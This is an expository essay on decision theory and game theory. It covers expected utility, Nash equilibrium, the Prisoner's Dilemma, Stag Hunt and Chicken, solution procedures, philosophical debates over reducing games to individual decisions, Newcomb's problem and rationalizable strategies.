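# Decision theory, game theory, and procedures for solving games

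## What do decision theory and game theory each study?

Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcomes of its choices. Game theory studies situations in which several agents choose and each one's result depends on what the others do, as in chess, wage bargaining or an arms race. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book also contains a method of measuring utility that decision theorists still use.

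Decision theory and game theory both assess choices by an agent's preferences over outcomes and its beliefs about how likely those outcomes are. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's *Philosophy of Game Theory*, they differ in where the likelihoods come from. In decision theory, the agent gets them from an outside source, as a walker gets the chance of rain from a forecast. In game theory, a player has to estimate what the others will do by working out how they will reason, while they do the same about her.

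### Decision problems

A decision problem has acts, which are the agent's options, and states, which are the ways the world might be that the agent does not control. Each act in each state leads to an outcome. The agent assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, which is a number measuring how much the agent wants it. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She may end up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying the umbrella, or wet. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her, and she thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent.

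| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results: EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(act, state). Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and taking it has expected utility 6, because its utility is 6 whether or not it rains. Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, so she should leave the umbrella at home. If the chance of rain were above 40 per cent, she should take it.

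The 6 can be measured with gambles, a method von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed. We assign the best outcome 10 and the worst 0, then ask the walker what odds would make her indifferent between the middle outcome for sure and a lottery between the other two. If she names a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the middle outcome gets a 6. This is also why her choice flips at a 40 per cent chance of rain, when leaving the umbrella behind is the same lottery. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen point out that a scale built from one person's judgments can't be used to compare her utilities with anyone else's. So when two players below each receive 4, they are not necessarily equally pleased.

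The theory also doesn't require the walker to do this arithmetic. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, maximising expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and rational people need only act as if they maximised it. They may do so by habit or rule of thumb. So even with one agent, the standard a choice should meet differs from the method used to reach it, and the difference is greater with several agents.

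### Crusoe and the exchange economy

Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained why they wanted a new theory by contrasting two economies. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, must use his goods to get the most satisfaction he can. This is an ordinary maximisation problem. The weather may spoil his crop, but it follows statistical laws, so he can assign probabilities to it and maximise his average satisfaction.

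A participant in an exchange economy also wants the best result he can get, but his result depends partly on what other people offer, buy and refuse. He controls only some of the variables that determine it, and the people who control the rest are trying to maximise their own results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that this is no longer a maximum problem. They also held that, while Crusoe can handle the weather by making statistical assumptions, the participant cannot handle other people's variables that way, because those people act on reasons just as he does. Not everyone accepts this second claim.

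The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the contrast with a river and three bridges. One bridge is safe, one lies under a cliff from which rocks fall, and one has cobras on it. A traveller who watches for a while may conclude that the rocks would kill him one time in ten and the cobras one time in five. These risks do not change because he is studying them, so he takes the safe bridge. Now suppose the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at one bridge and will shoot him if he crosses there. She will expect him at the safe bridge, which is a reason to risk the rocks. But she is as well informed as he is and can follow that reasoning, which is a reason to try the cobras, and she can follow that too. If any argument singles out one bridge for him, she can work through the same argument and wait there.

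### Strategies and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a utility to every strategy profile. A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for each player. In a game with many moves, such as chess, a strategy is a plan that gives an action for every position in which the player might have to move. The games discussed below have one move per player, so a strategy is just a choice. The players choose "simultaneously", meaning that each chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Two firms that fix their advertising campaigns months apart are in a simultaneous game if neither knows what the other has settled on.

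Game theorists also include everything that might sway a player in the payoffs. If Row would feel guilty about letting Column down, her payoff in that cell is already lower because of it. This rules out some objections to what follows, because players who care about each other's results in ways the table doesn't reflect are playing a different game.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, supplied the idea on which most later work rests. He considered players who act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, and defined an equilibrium point, now the Nash equilibrium, as a strategy profile in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, the profile s is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy r that i could use,

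u_i(s) ≥ u_i(s with r in place of i's own strategy).

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an easy way to find such profiles in a two-player table. You underline Row's best payoff in each column and Column's best payoff in each row. Any cell with both payoffs underlined is an equilibrium.

In some games, no cell qualifies. At the river, whichever bridges the two pick, either the fugitive or the pursuer would rather have picked a different one. The players can randomise instead. A pure strategy is one of the options in the table, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A player values a mixed strategy at its expected utility.

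If the fugitive's utility is his chance of surviving and the pursuer's is the chance that he dies, then in equilibrium each must randomise so that the other does equally well at every bridge. If the pursuer waits at the three bridges with probabilities a, b and c, the fugitive survives with probability 1 − a by the safe bridge, 0.9 × (1 − b) by the rocks and 0.8 × (1 − c) by the cobras. With a + b + c = 1, these are equal when a, b and c are about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, so she waits most often at the safe bridge. The same reasoning gives the fugitive probabilities of about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, so he goes most often to the cobras. He survives about 60 per cent of the time.

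Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof takes any strategy profile and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would do better than the player's current mixture. If the shift leaves a profile unchanged, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the profile is an equilibrium. Because the shift is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one profile unchanged. The proof does not show how to compute an equilibrium.

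In a mixed equilibrium, the pursuer's probabilities make all three bridges equally good for the fugitive, so he has no reason to randomise as the equilibrium requires and could just take the bridge with the rocks. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen discuss two ways of reading the probabilities that avoid this problem. They may be the shares of a large population that play each pure strategy, or they may express other people's uncertainty about what a player who is not randomising will do. On the second reading, a mixed strategy resembles the probabilities in the umbrella problem, except that the uncertainty is about another person's choice instead of the rain.

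### Four games

Four games will recur throughout. In the tables, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate with the other or defect. The name comes from a story about two partners in crime who are questioned separately, where cooperating means keeping silent and defecting means confessing.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
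| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that another strategy does better whatever the opponent does. The same holds for Column. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives them 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Schwarz notes that athletes deciding whether to take steroids face the same problem. The drug helps them whether or not their rivals take it, so they all take it, even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

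In the Stag Hunt, two hunters have lost sight of each other. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither strategy is dominated in this game. Each player does best to match the other, getting 4 rather than 3 against a stag hunter and 3 rather than 0 against a hare hunter. There are therefore two pure equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both players prefer the first. When players use mixed strategies, their payoffs are expected utilities. If Row tosses a fair coin to choose between stag and hare, and Column hunts stag with probability 0.8, Row's expected utility is 0.5 × (0.8 × 4) + 0.5 × 3 = 3.1.

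Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Each can swerve or dare to keep going.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver's best reply is to dare if the other swerves and to swerve if the other dares, so the pure equilibria are the two profiles in which exactly one driver dares. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Both swerving gives each driver 6, but it is not an equilibrium because either could get 7 by daring instead.

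In the last game, two players try to divide ten dollars. Each writes down a demand between zero and ten dollars without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to ten dollars or less, each player receives what they demanded. Otherwise, both receive nothing. Each player's utility equals the number of dollars they receive.

If the demands total less than ten dollars, either player could have gained by asking for more. If they total exactly ten, a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less receives less, so every such pair is an equilibrium, such as five and five, seven and three, or ten and zero. Both demanding the full ten is also an equilibrium. Both then get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only their own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim. This makes twelve pure equilibria in whole dollars, or infinitely many if the players can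 demand any fraction of a dollar.

### Solutions, solution concepts and procedures

People use the word "solution" for several things in this field. A solution concept is a rule that assigns to each game a set of strategy profiles, which may be empty or contain several. Nash equilibrium is one solution concept, and the elimination of dominated strategies is another. Elimination leaves a single profile in the Prisoner's Dilemma but removes nothing from the Stag Hunt. A solution is a profile that a solution concept assigns to a particular game. For example, the Stag Hunt has two solutions under Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

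Nash used a stricter standard, calling a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that when each player picks a strategy from any equilibrium, the resulting profile is also an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, always meet this standard, even when they have many equilibria. Schwarz gives an example with four pure equilibria, where the players can choose among them arbitrarily because every combination is an equilibrium and all four are worth the same. The Stag Hunt fails, because if Row takes "stag" from one equilibrium and Column takes "hare" from the other, Row catches nothing. Chicken also fails, since two drivers who each pick the equilibrium they prefer will crash, and so does the division of ten dollars. Three of the four games therefore have no solution by Nash's standard, although he had proved that they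 all have equilibria if demands are in whole dollars.

Nash knew that people nonetheless manage to play such games. One of his examples is an unsolvable game with two pure equilibria, one better for the first player and the other better for the second. He remarks, without explaining why, that empirical tests show a tendency towards one of them. In that equilibrium, each player's strategy risks a loss of at most 1, while the strategies of the other equilibrium risk a loss of 4. That may be why people tended towards it, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't include this kind of caution.

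Even a complete and correct list of equilibria does not tell a hunter what to do. If you are one of the hunters, you should hunt stag if the probability p that your partner does so is above 3/4, because stag is worth 4p to you and hare is worth 3. Your partner is in the same position and will hunt stag only if he is more than three-quarters confident that you will. His confidence depends on how confident he thinks you are in him, and so on. Schwarz works through the same regress for two friends trying to meet at one of two parties, and asks whether they could escape it by each treating the other's options as equally likely. In the Stag Hunt, a probability of 1/2 makes stag worth 2 and hare worth 3, so you would hunt hare. But your partner can reason in the same way, and if he does, he is certain to hunt hare, so 1/2 was the wrong probability. Any belief about your partner, from certainty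 that he will hunt stag to certainty that he will hunt hare, is consistent with some set of expectations the two of you could have about each other.

You lack a solution-finding procedure, which is an algorithm that takes what one player knows about a game and the other players and returns that player's move. Schwarz's underlining method is an algorithm, but it isn't a solution-finding procedure because it takes a table and returns profiles. A profile specifies a move for each hunter, and a hunter can carry out only his own.

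Procedures of the required kind are easy to invent. A cautious one chooses the strategy whose worst result is best, and in the Stag Hunt it returns "hare". Another lists the pure equilibria, removes any that is worse for every player than another equilibrium, and returns the player's strategy in the one that remains. In the Stag Hunt it returns "stag". In Chicken, the cautious procedure returns "swerve", so two players who both use it get 6 each, but their strategies do not form an equilibrium. The second procedure cannot remove any of the pure equilibria in Chicken, so more than one remains and it returns no move.

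A player's knowledge of the others can matter as much as the payoffs. Schwarz imagines a driver in Chicken who is mad and will go straight whatever happens. If his opponent knows this and maximises expected utility, she will swerve, because swerving gives her 2 and going straight gives her 0. The madman then gets 7, both because of how he decides and because his opponent knows how he decides.

Two large questions remain. The first is whether game theory is more than decision theory applied to a special case. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, describes the standard account, in which game theory is the wider subject and decision theory covers the special case of one-person games, or "games against nature", a phrase he dislikes. Schwarz takes the opposite view, that a game is a decision problem in which the states are other people's actions, and that it needs no decision theory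 of its own. The second question is what we gain by studying the procedures that find a player's move when we already know the game's equilibria. This question matters more when the players are programs that can read each other's code, because each can then respond to the other's procedure.

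## Can another player be treated as one more uncertain event?

The claim that games need no decision theory of their own rests on a short argument:

1. A player in a game is uncertain what the other players will do.
2. A rational player expresses her uncertainty as probabilities.
3. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given her probabilities and utilities.
4. So a rational player assigns probabilities to the others' moves and maximises expected utility, and she needs no further principle of choice.

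On this view, the Stag Hunt is the umbrella problem with a different payoff table. The states are "my partner hunts stag" and "my partner hunts hare" instead of rain and no rain. A hunter hunts stag if she thinks the probability that her partner will hunt stag is above 3/4.

Schwarz accepts this conclusion but still thinks games deserve separate study, partly because we can often predict other people's actions, unlike rain, from what they want.

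Spohn defends a strict version of the argument. Other people, he writes, are as much a part of the outer world as anything else, and in many daily routines we treat them that way. A driver, for example, has definite expectations about the traffic without thinking about other drivers' motives. For Spohn, game theory begins when someone explains other people's behaviour by supposing that they too have aims and beliefs and maximise expected utility. Game theory is therefore the special case of decision theory in which the decision-maker uses decision theory to predict the people around her.

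Spohn therefore rejects the cautious rule of choosing the strategy whose worst result is best, even for zero-sum games, where it has the most defenders. The payoffs in a game's table are often already averages over chance events such as dice rolls. A player who applies the cautious rule to that table averages over the dice but assumes the worst about her opponent. Spohn sees no principle for deciding which uncertainties to average over and which to treat pessimistically.

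### Where do the probabilities come from?

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what the argument would mean for game theory. They took the subjective view of probability, on which a probability measures one person's degree of belief and reasonable people may differ. As Levi (1998) summarises their case in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a player can use expected utility theory to choose a move given her probabilities for the others' moves, but no standard of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. Whether the others maximise expected utility, and whether they think she does, are empirical questions, as is what they want, and she should use whatever evidence she has. According to Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, Kadane and Larkey proposed giving up both equilibrium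 and the analysis of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, and looking to fields such as cognitive psychology for the probabilities.

The division of ten dollars illustrates the proposal. Suppose Row thinks Column will demand four dollars with probability 0.1, five with probability 0.6 and six with probability 0.3. If she demands four, she is sure to get it. If she demands five, she gets it only when Column demands five or less, so her expected utility is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Demanding six is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. She therefore demands four. Column is confident that Row will demand five, so he demands five. Their demands total nine dollars, so one dollar goes unclaimed and the outcome is not an equilibrium. But each player did what was best given their beliefs, and Kadane and Larkey see nothing irrational in that.

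They also concluded that some of the usual ways of sorting games matter less than game theorists suppose. A player needs a probability distribution over what the others will do, whether there is one opponent or five and whether their interests are opposed or shared. Whether people play a game once or many times matters more than in the conventional theory. This makes sense if probabilities should come from evidence, because earlier rounds supply it.

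Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were discarding information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, that is evidence about what they will do, and solution concepts are attempts to work out what follows from it. He added that game theory can help a player form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

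A game from Schwarz's textbook shows what Harsanyi had in mind.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Row believes Column will play Left with probability 0.6. Up is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 to her and Down is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so she plays Up. But Column does better with Right whatever Row does. If Row knows that Column is rational and has these payoffs, she should give Left a probability of zero and play Down.

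Kadane and Larkey can accept all of this. If Row has evidence that Column is rational, she should use it like any other evidence. They deny only that she may assume Column is rational without evidence. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), they argued that research on decision-making often confuses normative statements, about how people should choose, with positive ones, about how they do choose. Row's expected utility depends on the positive statement "Column will play Right", not on the normative statement "Column should play Right".

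Harsanyi, however, wanted more than the elimination of foolish moves. In the first of two papers from the 1960s that Spohn quotes, he agreed that a player whose expectations about the others were given would face an ordinary maximisation problem. But he thought game theory could not take those expectations as given, because one of its main tasks was to find out which expectations intelligent players can rationally have about each other. In the second paper, he claimed that the payoffs determine the players' probabilities.

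Row can predict Column's choice from his payoffs and his rationality in the table above, but not in the Stag Hunt. Spohn argues that we should expect this, because a belief is rational only in relation to someone's evidence. If Row knows only Column's payoffs and that he is rational, she can rule out his dominated strategies and any others that become dominated once those are gone. Assuming that she also forms her beliefs rationally doesn't help, because rules for forming beliefs specify how to respond to evidence, and she has no more of it. Spohn admits that he cannot prove this for every rule someone might propose.

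Spohn makes the same complaint about a later theory by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players start with prior probabilities for each other's moves and a mathematical procedure adjusts those probabilities until they settle on one equilibrium. He sees no reason for a player to revise her probabilities when she has learned nothing new.

Spohn seems to be right about the Stag Hunt. To infer from the payoffs that the other hunter will hunt stag, a player needs a principle something like "expect people to aim at the equilibrium that is best for everyone", which does not follow from maximising expected utility. If Harsanyi is right that some such principle is part of rationality, the argument at the start of this section is still sound, but it gives a player only a complete theory of choice, and she also needs a theory of what to believe about people who are reasoning about her.

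Spohn suggests that the beliefs come from experience. He imagines Charlie and Lucy playing the same zero-sum game repeatedly. Each treats the other as an irregular die, estimates from past rounds how often it lands on each side, and maximises expected utility against that estimate. If the game has exactly one equilibrium, the frequencies of their moves converge to it, and so do their beliefs about each other. Spohn adapted this from a process that George Brown proposed in 1951 and concedes that the result hardly extends beyond two-person zero-sum games. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who each began by expecting the other to hunt hare would hunt hare themselves, see their expectations confirmed and continue, so the probabilities they learned from experience would depend on their initial expectations.

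### An opponent who responds

People also differ from the weather in that they may react to what we do. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. One firm, the leader, chooses its output first. The other, the follower, sees this choice and then chooses its own output.

If the leader produces L and the follower F, the follower earns F × (12 − L − F), which is greatest when F = 6 − L/2. A leader who knows this can put the follower's response into its own profit:

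L × (12 − L − (6 − L/2)) = L × (6 − L/2).

This is greatest at L = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18.

Suppose the leader treats the follower's output as fixed at 4, as a farmer might treat next month's rainfall. It expects to earn L × (8 − L), so it produces 4. The follower's best response is also 4, so the price is 4 and the leader earns 16.

The second leader loses 2 even though it correctly predicted that the follower would produce 4. It wrongly believed that the follower would still produce 4 if the leader produced 6, which would have pushed the price down to 2 and the leader's profit to 12. In fact, the follower would have cut back to 3. The leader could have played this game for years without seeing anything to correct its belief.

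A decision theorist can easily describe the better leader. The leader needs a separate probability distribution over the follower's output for each output it could choose, instead of one distribution for all of them. In *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) turned this into a general result. They were answering Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, who had argued in 2004 that a firm setting up fraud-detection software would do better with game theory than with decision analysis. Van Binsbergen and Marx thought the comparison gave the decision analyst a naive model of how the software's users would respond.

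Their method gives each player a decision tree. Each player's decisions appear in the other's tree as chance events, with probabilities that must match what the player actually decides. They proved that if a follower has exactly one best response to each of the leader's acts, then any equilibrium in which both players make their best choice at every point, without randomising, corresponds to such a pair of trees. The same holds for any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium when the players move simultaneously.

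One of their examples shows how much a decision-maker may need to know about someone else's payoffs. A leader chooses product design A or B, and a follower then chooses C or D.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| B | 30, a | 10, 30 − a |

The follower responds to A with D, which gives the leader 20. It responds to B with C if a is above 15, and with D if a is below 15. So the leader should choose B when a is above 15, for a payoff of 30, and A when a is below 15. The leader's best choice depends on a, even though a appears only in the follower's payoffs. A leader who treated the follower's choice as a chance event with fixed probabilities would have no reason to find out what a was.

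These results are limited because their proofs start from an equilibrium and build the trees to fit it. In the Stag Hunt, we could build one pair of trees in which each hunter is certain the other will hunt stag, and another in which each is certain the other will hunt hare. Both pairs are correct, so a hunter drawing up her tree still has to decide which probability to write on it. Van Binsbergen and Marx acknowledge that when one player moves first and the other sees the move, game theory adds advice on what the decision-maker should believe about the other player.

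### Two trees that never agree

van Binsbergen and Marx also give a game in which decision analysis of the ordinary kind breaks down. A worker chooses whether to work or shirk while a firm chooses whether to inspect. Suppose the wage is 10, working costs the worker 4 and inspecting costs the firm 2. The firm pays the wage unless it catches the worker shirking.

Suppose the firm first believes the worker will shirk with probability 0.5. An inspection then saves it 5 in wages on average and costs 2, so the firm inspects. But a worker who expects an inspection will work, and a firm that expects the worker to work won't inspect. A worker who expects no inspection will shirk, and then the firm should inspect. If we keep solving one tree and copying the answer into the other, we repeat this cycle forever.

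The trees agree only when the firm inspects with probability 0.4 and the worker shirks with probability 0.2. At those probabilities, each player is indifferent between their two options. Van Binsbergen and Marx therefore have to extend decision analysis so that a decision-maker may randomise between equally good acts. Even then, a single pass through the trees can't produce the probabilities, and one has to solve for both players at once. Van Binsbergen and Marx think this remains a real difference between decision analysis and game theory.

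Spohn would not let the players randomise, because a mixture of two acts can never be better than the better of the two. He reads the numbers as beliefs, so the firm is 20 per cent confident that the worker will shirk, and the worker is 40 per cent confident that the firm will inspect. Spohn proved that, in any two-person game, the players' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each is rational and knows the other's rationality, utilities and beliefs. If the firm knows what the worker believes and wants, it will give positive probability only to acts that are best for the worker given that belief, and the same holds for the worker's beliefs about the firm. Each belief, taken as a mixed strategy, is therefore a best reply to the other. Spohn calls the theorem trivial, but it shows that a strict decision theorist must also assume that each player knows what the other believes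 in order to reach an equilibrium. He finds this harder to justify than assuming that each knows what the other wants.

### Can a player predict her own move?

To predict whether Column will hunt stag, Row has to consider how likely he thinks it is that she will, so her beliefs about him lead back to her own choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person who is still deliberating cannot assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Suppose the walker can buy a bet that pays ten dollars if she takes her umbrella. The price she will pay is weak evidence of what she expected to do, because she can make sure of winning by taking the umbrella. If she were already certain that she would leave it at home, taking it would no longer be an option, and she would have nothing left to decide.

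One can dispute both points. A walker who nearly always leaves her umbrella behind may be 95 per cent confident that she will do so today and still stop to think about whether to take it. The bet is a bad way to measure her confidence, but that doesn't show she has none.

Even if Levi is right, Row can compare stag with hare without any view about which she will choose, because the formula for expected utility has probabilities for states and none for acts. She doesn't need such a view to think about Column's beliefs either. The claim that Column is 80 per cent confident she will hunt stag is about Column, so Row can accept it without being 80 per cent confident herself. Spohn's theorem uses only claims of this kind. Levi's objection does count against models in which a player's probability distribution covers every player's move, including her own, but games can be reduced to decisions without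 such models.

### Can a player bet on her opponent's move?

A more damaging objection concerns the second step of the argument, that rational uncertainty takes the form of probabilities. This step usually rests on a theorem like the one Leonard Savage proved in 1954. If someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as though she had probabilities for the states and maximised expected utility. The axioms apply to a person who can rank every conceivable act, including bets on any state, but a player has only the strategies that the game gives her. Marco Mariotti, in *Decisions in games*, doubted that such axioms could justify using subjective probability in game theory, and he thought that other foundations for games were at least as convincing. In a 1995 paper that Aumann and Dreze quote, he concluded that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision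 theory".

Aumann and Dreze show why it matters which acts are available. To find Row's probability that Column will play Left, we would offer her a choice between a dollar if he plays Left and a dollar with some known chance, and adjust the chance until she was indifferent. This is harmless when the event is rain, because bets don't affect the rain. But a bet on Column's move gives Row a new stake in the game. Column may play differently because of it, in which case we have measured Row's beliefs about a different game.

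They illustrate this with a game in which two players want to coordinate.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

We would expect the players to choose Bottom and Right. We can then add a side bet that pays Row 8 if Column plays Left, and another that pays Column 8 if Row plays Top.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

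Neither player can affect their own side bet, so what each gains by switching strategies is the same as before and the equilibria are unchanged. But Top and Left is now the better equilibrium for both players, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects it. So the bets, which were supposed to reveal what the players would do, may have changed it. Hiding a bet from Column doesn't help. If he thinks Row might have one, that already affects how he sees the game, and if he is sure she has none, he is wrong.

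Aumann and Dreze solve this by using only strategies that Row already has. They consider lotteries that either give her a particular outcome or have her play the game with a particular strategy. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag already works like a bet that the other hunter will hunt stag, because Row gets 4 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose she is indifferent between hunting stag and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the outcome worth 4 and a 20 per cent chance of the outcome worth 0. Then her probability that he will hunt stag is 0.8, and we found it without adding anything to the game.

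They prove that this works in general under two assumptions. Row's preferences among these lotteries must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and she must prefer one lottery to another if it gives her a better result whatever Column does. Then there are utilities and probabilities such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The probabilities may not be unique. For example, if two of Column's strategies always lead to the same results, her preferences don't determine how to divide the probability between them. This doesn't affect the expected utility of anything she can do.

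Aumann and Dreze's repair departs from Savage's aim of deriving preferences from observable choices. To observe whether Row prefers one strategy to another, we would have to confine her to those two, which would change the game again. So Aumann and Dreze take her preferences among strategies as given, and they admit that they have no fully satisfactory way to interpret these preferences in terms of observable choices.

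How serious this is depends on what one thinks probabilities are. Someone who regards them as a summary of possible choices has reason to side with Mariotti. Spohn instead holds that people act as they do because of their beliefs and desires, so a theory of choice can start from those, just as physicists start from masses and forces. For him, Row's degree of belief that Column will play Left is a fact about Row, even if no one could measure it with a bet.

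### Players who choose alike

The last objection is about what "maximise expected utility" means. The leader's choice affected what the follower did, but sometimes one player's choice is evidence about the other's without affecting it.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. Someone with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. The open box holds a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

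David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. It can do so without his trying to predict anything, as long as the two prisoners think enough alike that each one's choice is a good sign of the other's.

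In the Prisoner's Dilemma as set out earlier, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose Row believes that, whichever option she chooses, Column will choose the same one with probability p. If she weights each result by its probability given her choice, then

EU(cooperate) = 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

EU(defect) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

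Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 0.71. If p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. With Lewis's dollar amounts, and utility equal to money, p only has to exceed 0.5005, so two people who think only slightly alike would meet the condition.

This way of calculating is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that Row can't affect what Column does, so she should use the same probability q that he cooperates, whichever option she is considering. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive whatever q is. Lewis himself took this side, however closely the prisoners' choices might be correlated.

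Defenders of evidential decision theory sometimes reply that the two theories rarely disagree in practice. Row usually knows a good deal about her own inclinations before she acts. If she and Column are alike because they have similar inclinations, she can already use hers to judge what to expect of him, and her final choice may add no evidence. In that case, p no longer describes her beliefs, and evidential decision theory also recommends defecting. But this reply doesn't cover cases where Column reasons exactly as she does from the same information. Her conclusion is then evidence about his, and she can't learn it before she reaches it.

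Levi's objection doesn't help the causal side here. Row needs the probability that Column cooperates given that Row cooperates, and she can judge this without assigning any probability to her own cooperating.

How a game reduces to individual decisions depends on which decision theory the players use. In the prisoner's dilemma, two causal decision theorists defect and reach the Nash equilibrium, while two evidential decision theorists who are sufficiently alike cooperate, which is not an equilibrium. Both groups can describe game theory as their own decision theory applied to other people, but they get different game theories. The definition of Nash equilibrium fits the causal view because it holds everyone else's strategy fixed while one player considers a change.

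The choice of decision theory also matters for coordination. In his example of the two parties, Schwarz asks what evidential decision theory recommends if you know that your friend Bob can replicate your reasoning. Meeting at the better party is worth 3 to each of you, meeting at the other is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. Whichever party you choose, you can expect to find Bob there, so an evidential decision theorist compares 3 with 2 and goes to the better party. A causal decision theorist can't reason this way. If she expects Bob to be at the worse party, she should go there, and if he reasons as she does, she will find him there.

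## When does individual rationality lead players to an equilibrium?

Spohn's theorem gives a Nash equilibrium, but only for players who already know each other's beliefs. To see how much players must know to reach an equilibrium, we can start with players who know only the game and that they are all rational, then add assumptions one at a time. In every result below except the last, a rational player maximises causal expected utility.

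### Rationalizable strategies

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that players treat each other's choices as uncertain events. He also assumed it is common knowledge what the payoffs are and that all players obey Savage's axioms, so that each maximises expected utility given some probabilities. A strategy that a player could choose under these assumptions is rationalizable. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the same idea independently.

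A rationalizable strategy is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do. That belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best replies to some belief those players could hold, and so on without end. In a two-player game, we can find the rationalizable strategies by crossing out every strategy in the table that is not a best reply to any belief, then repeating this with the smaller table until there are no more to cross out. In Schwarz's game where Column always does better with Right, we eliminate Left in the first round and Up in the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we eliminate cooperation in the first round.

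In the Stag Hunt, neither strategy can be eliminated. Row can justify hunting stag by expecting Column to hunt stag, which she explains by supposing that he expects her to hunt stag, and so on. She can justify hunting hare in the same way. But if Row is certain they will both hunt stag and Column is certain they will both hunt hare, Row hunts stag alone and catches nothing. Both players are rational, and neither doubts the other's rationality, but the result is not an equilibrium.

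No strategy can be eliminated in Chicken either, because each is the best reply to the other. In the division of ten dollars, a demand of d dollars is a best reply to a demand of 10 − d, so every demand from zero to ten is rationalizable. Common knowledge of rationality therefore rules out no strategies in three of the four games.

It can also leave several strategies in a game with only one Nash equilibrium. Bernheim gives an example, shown here without each player's fourth strategy, which the crossing out removes.

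| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Centre | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

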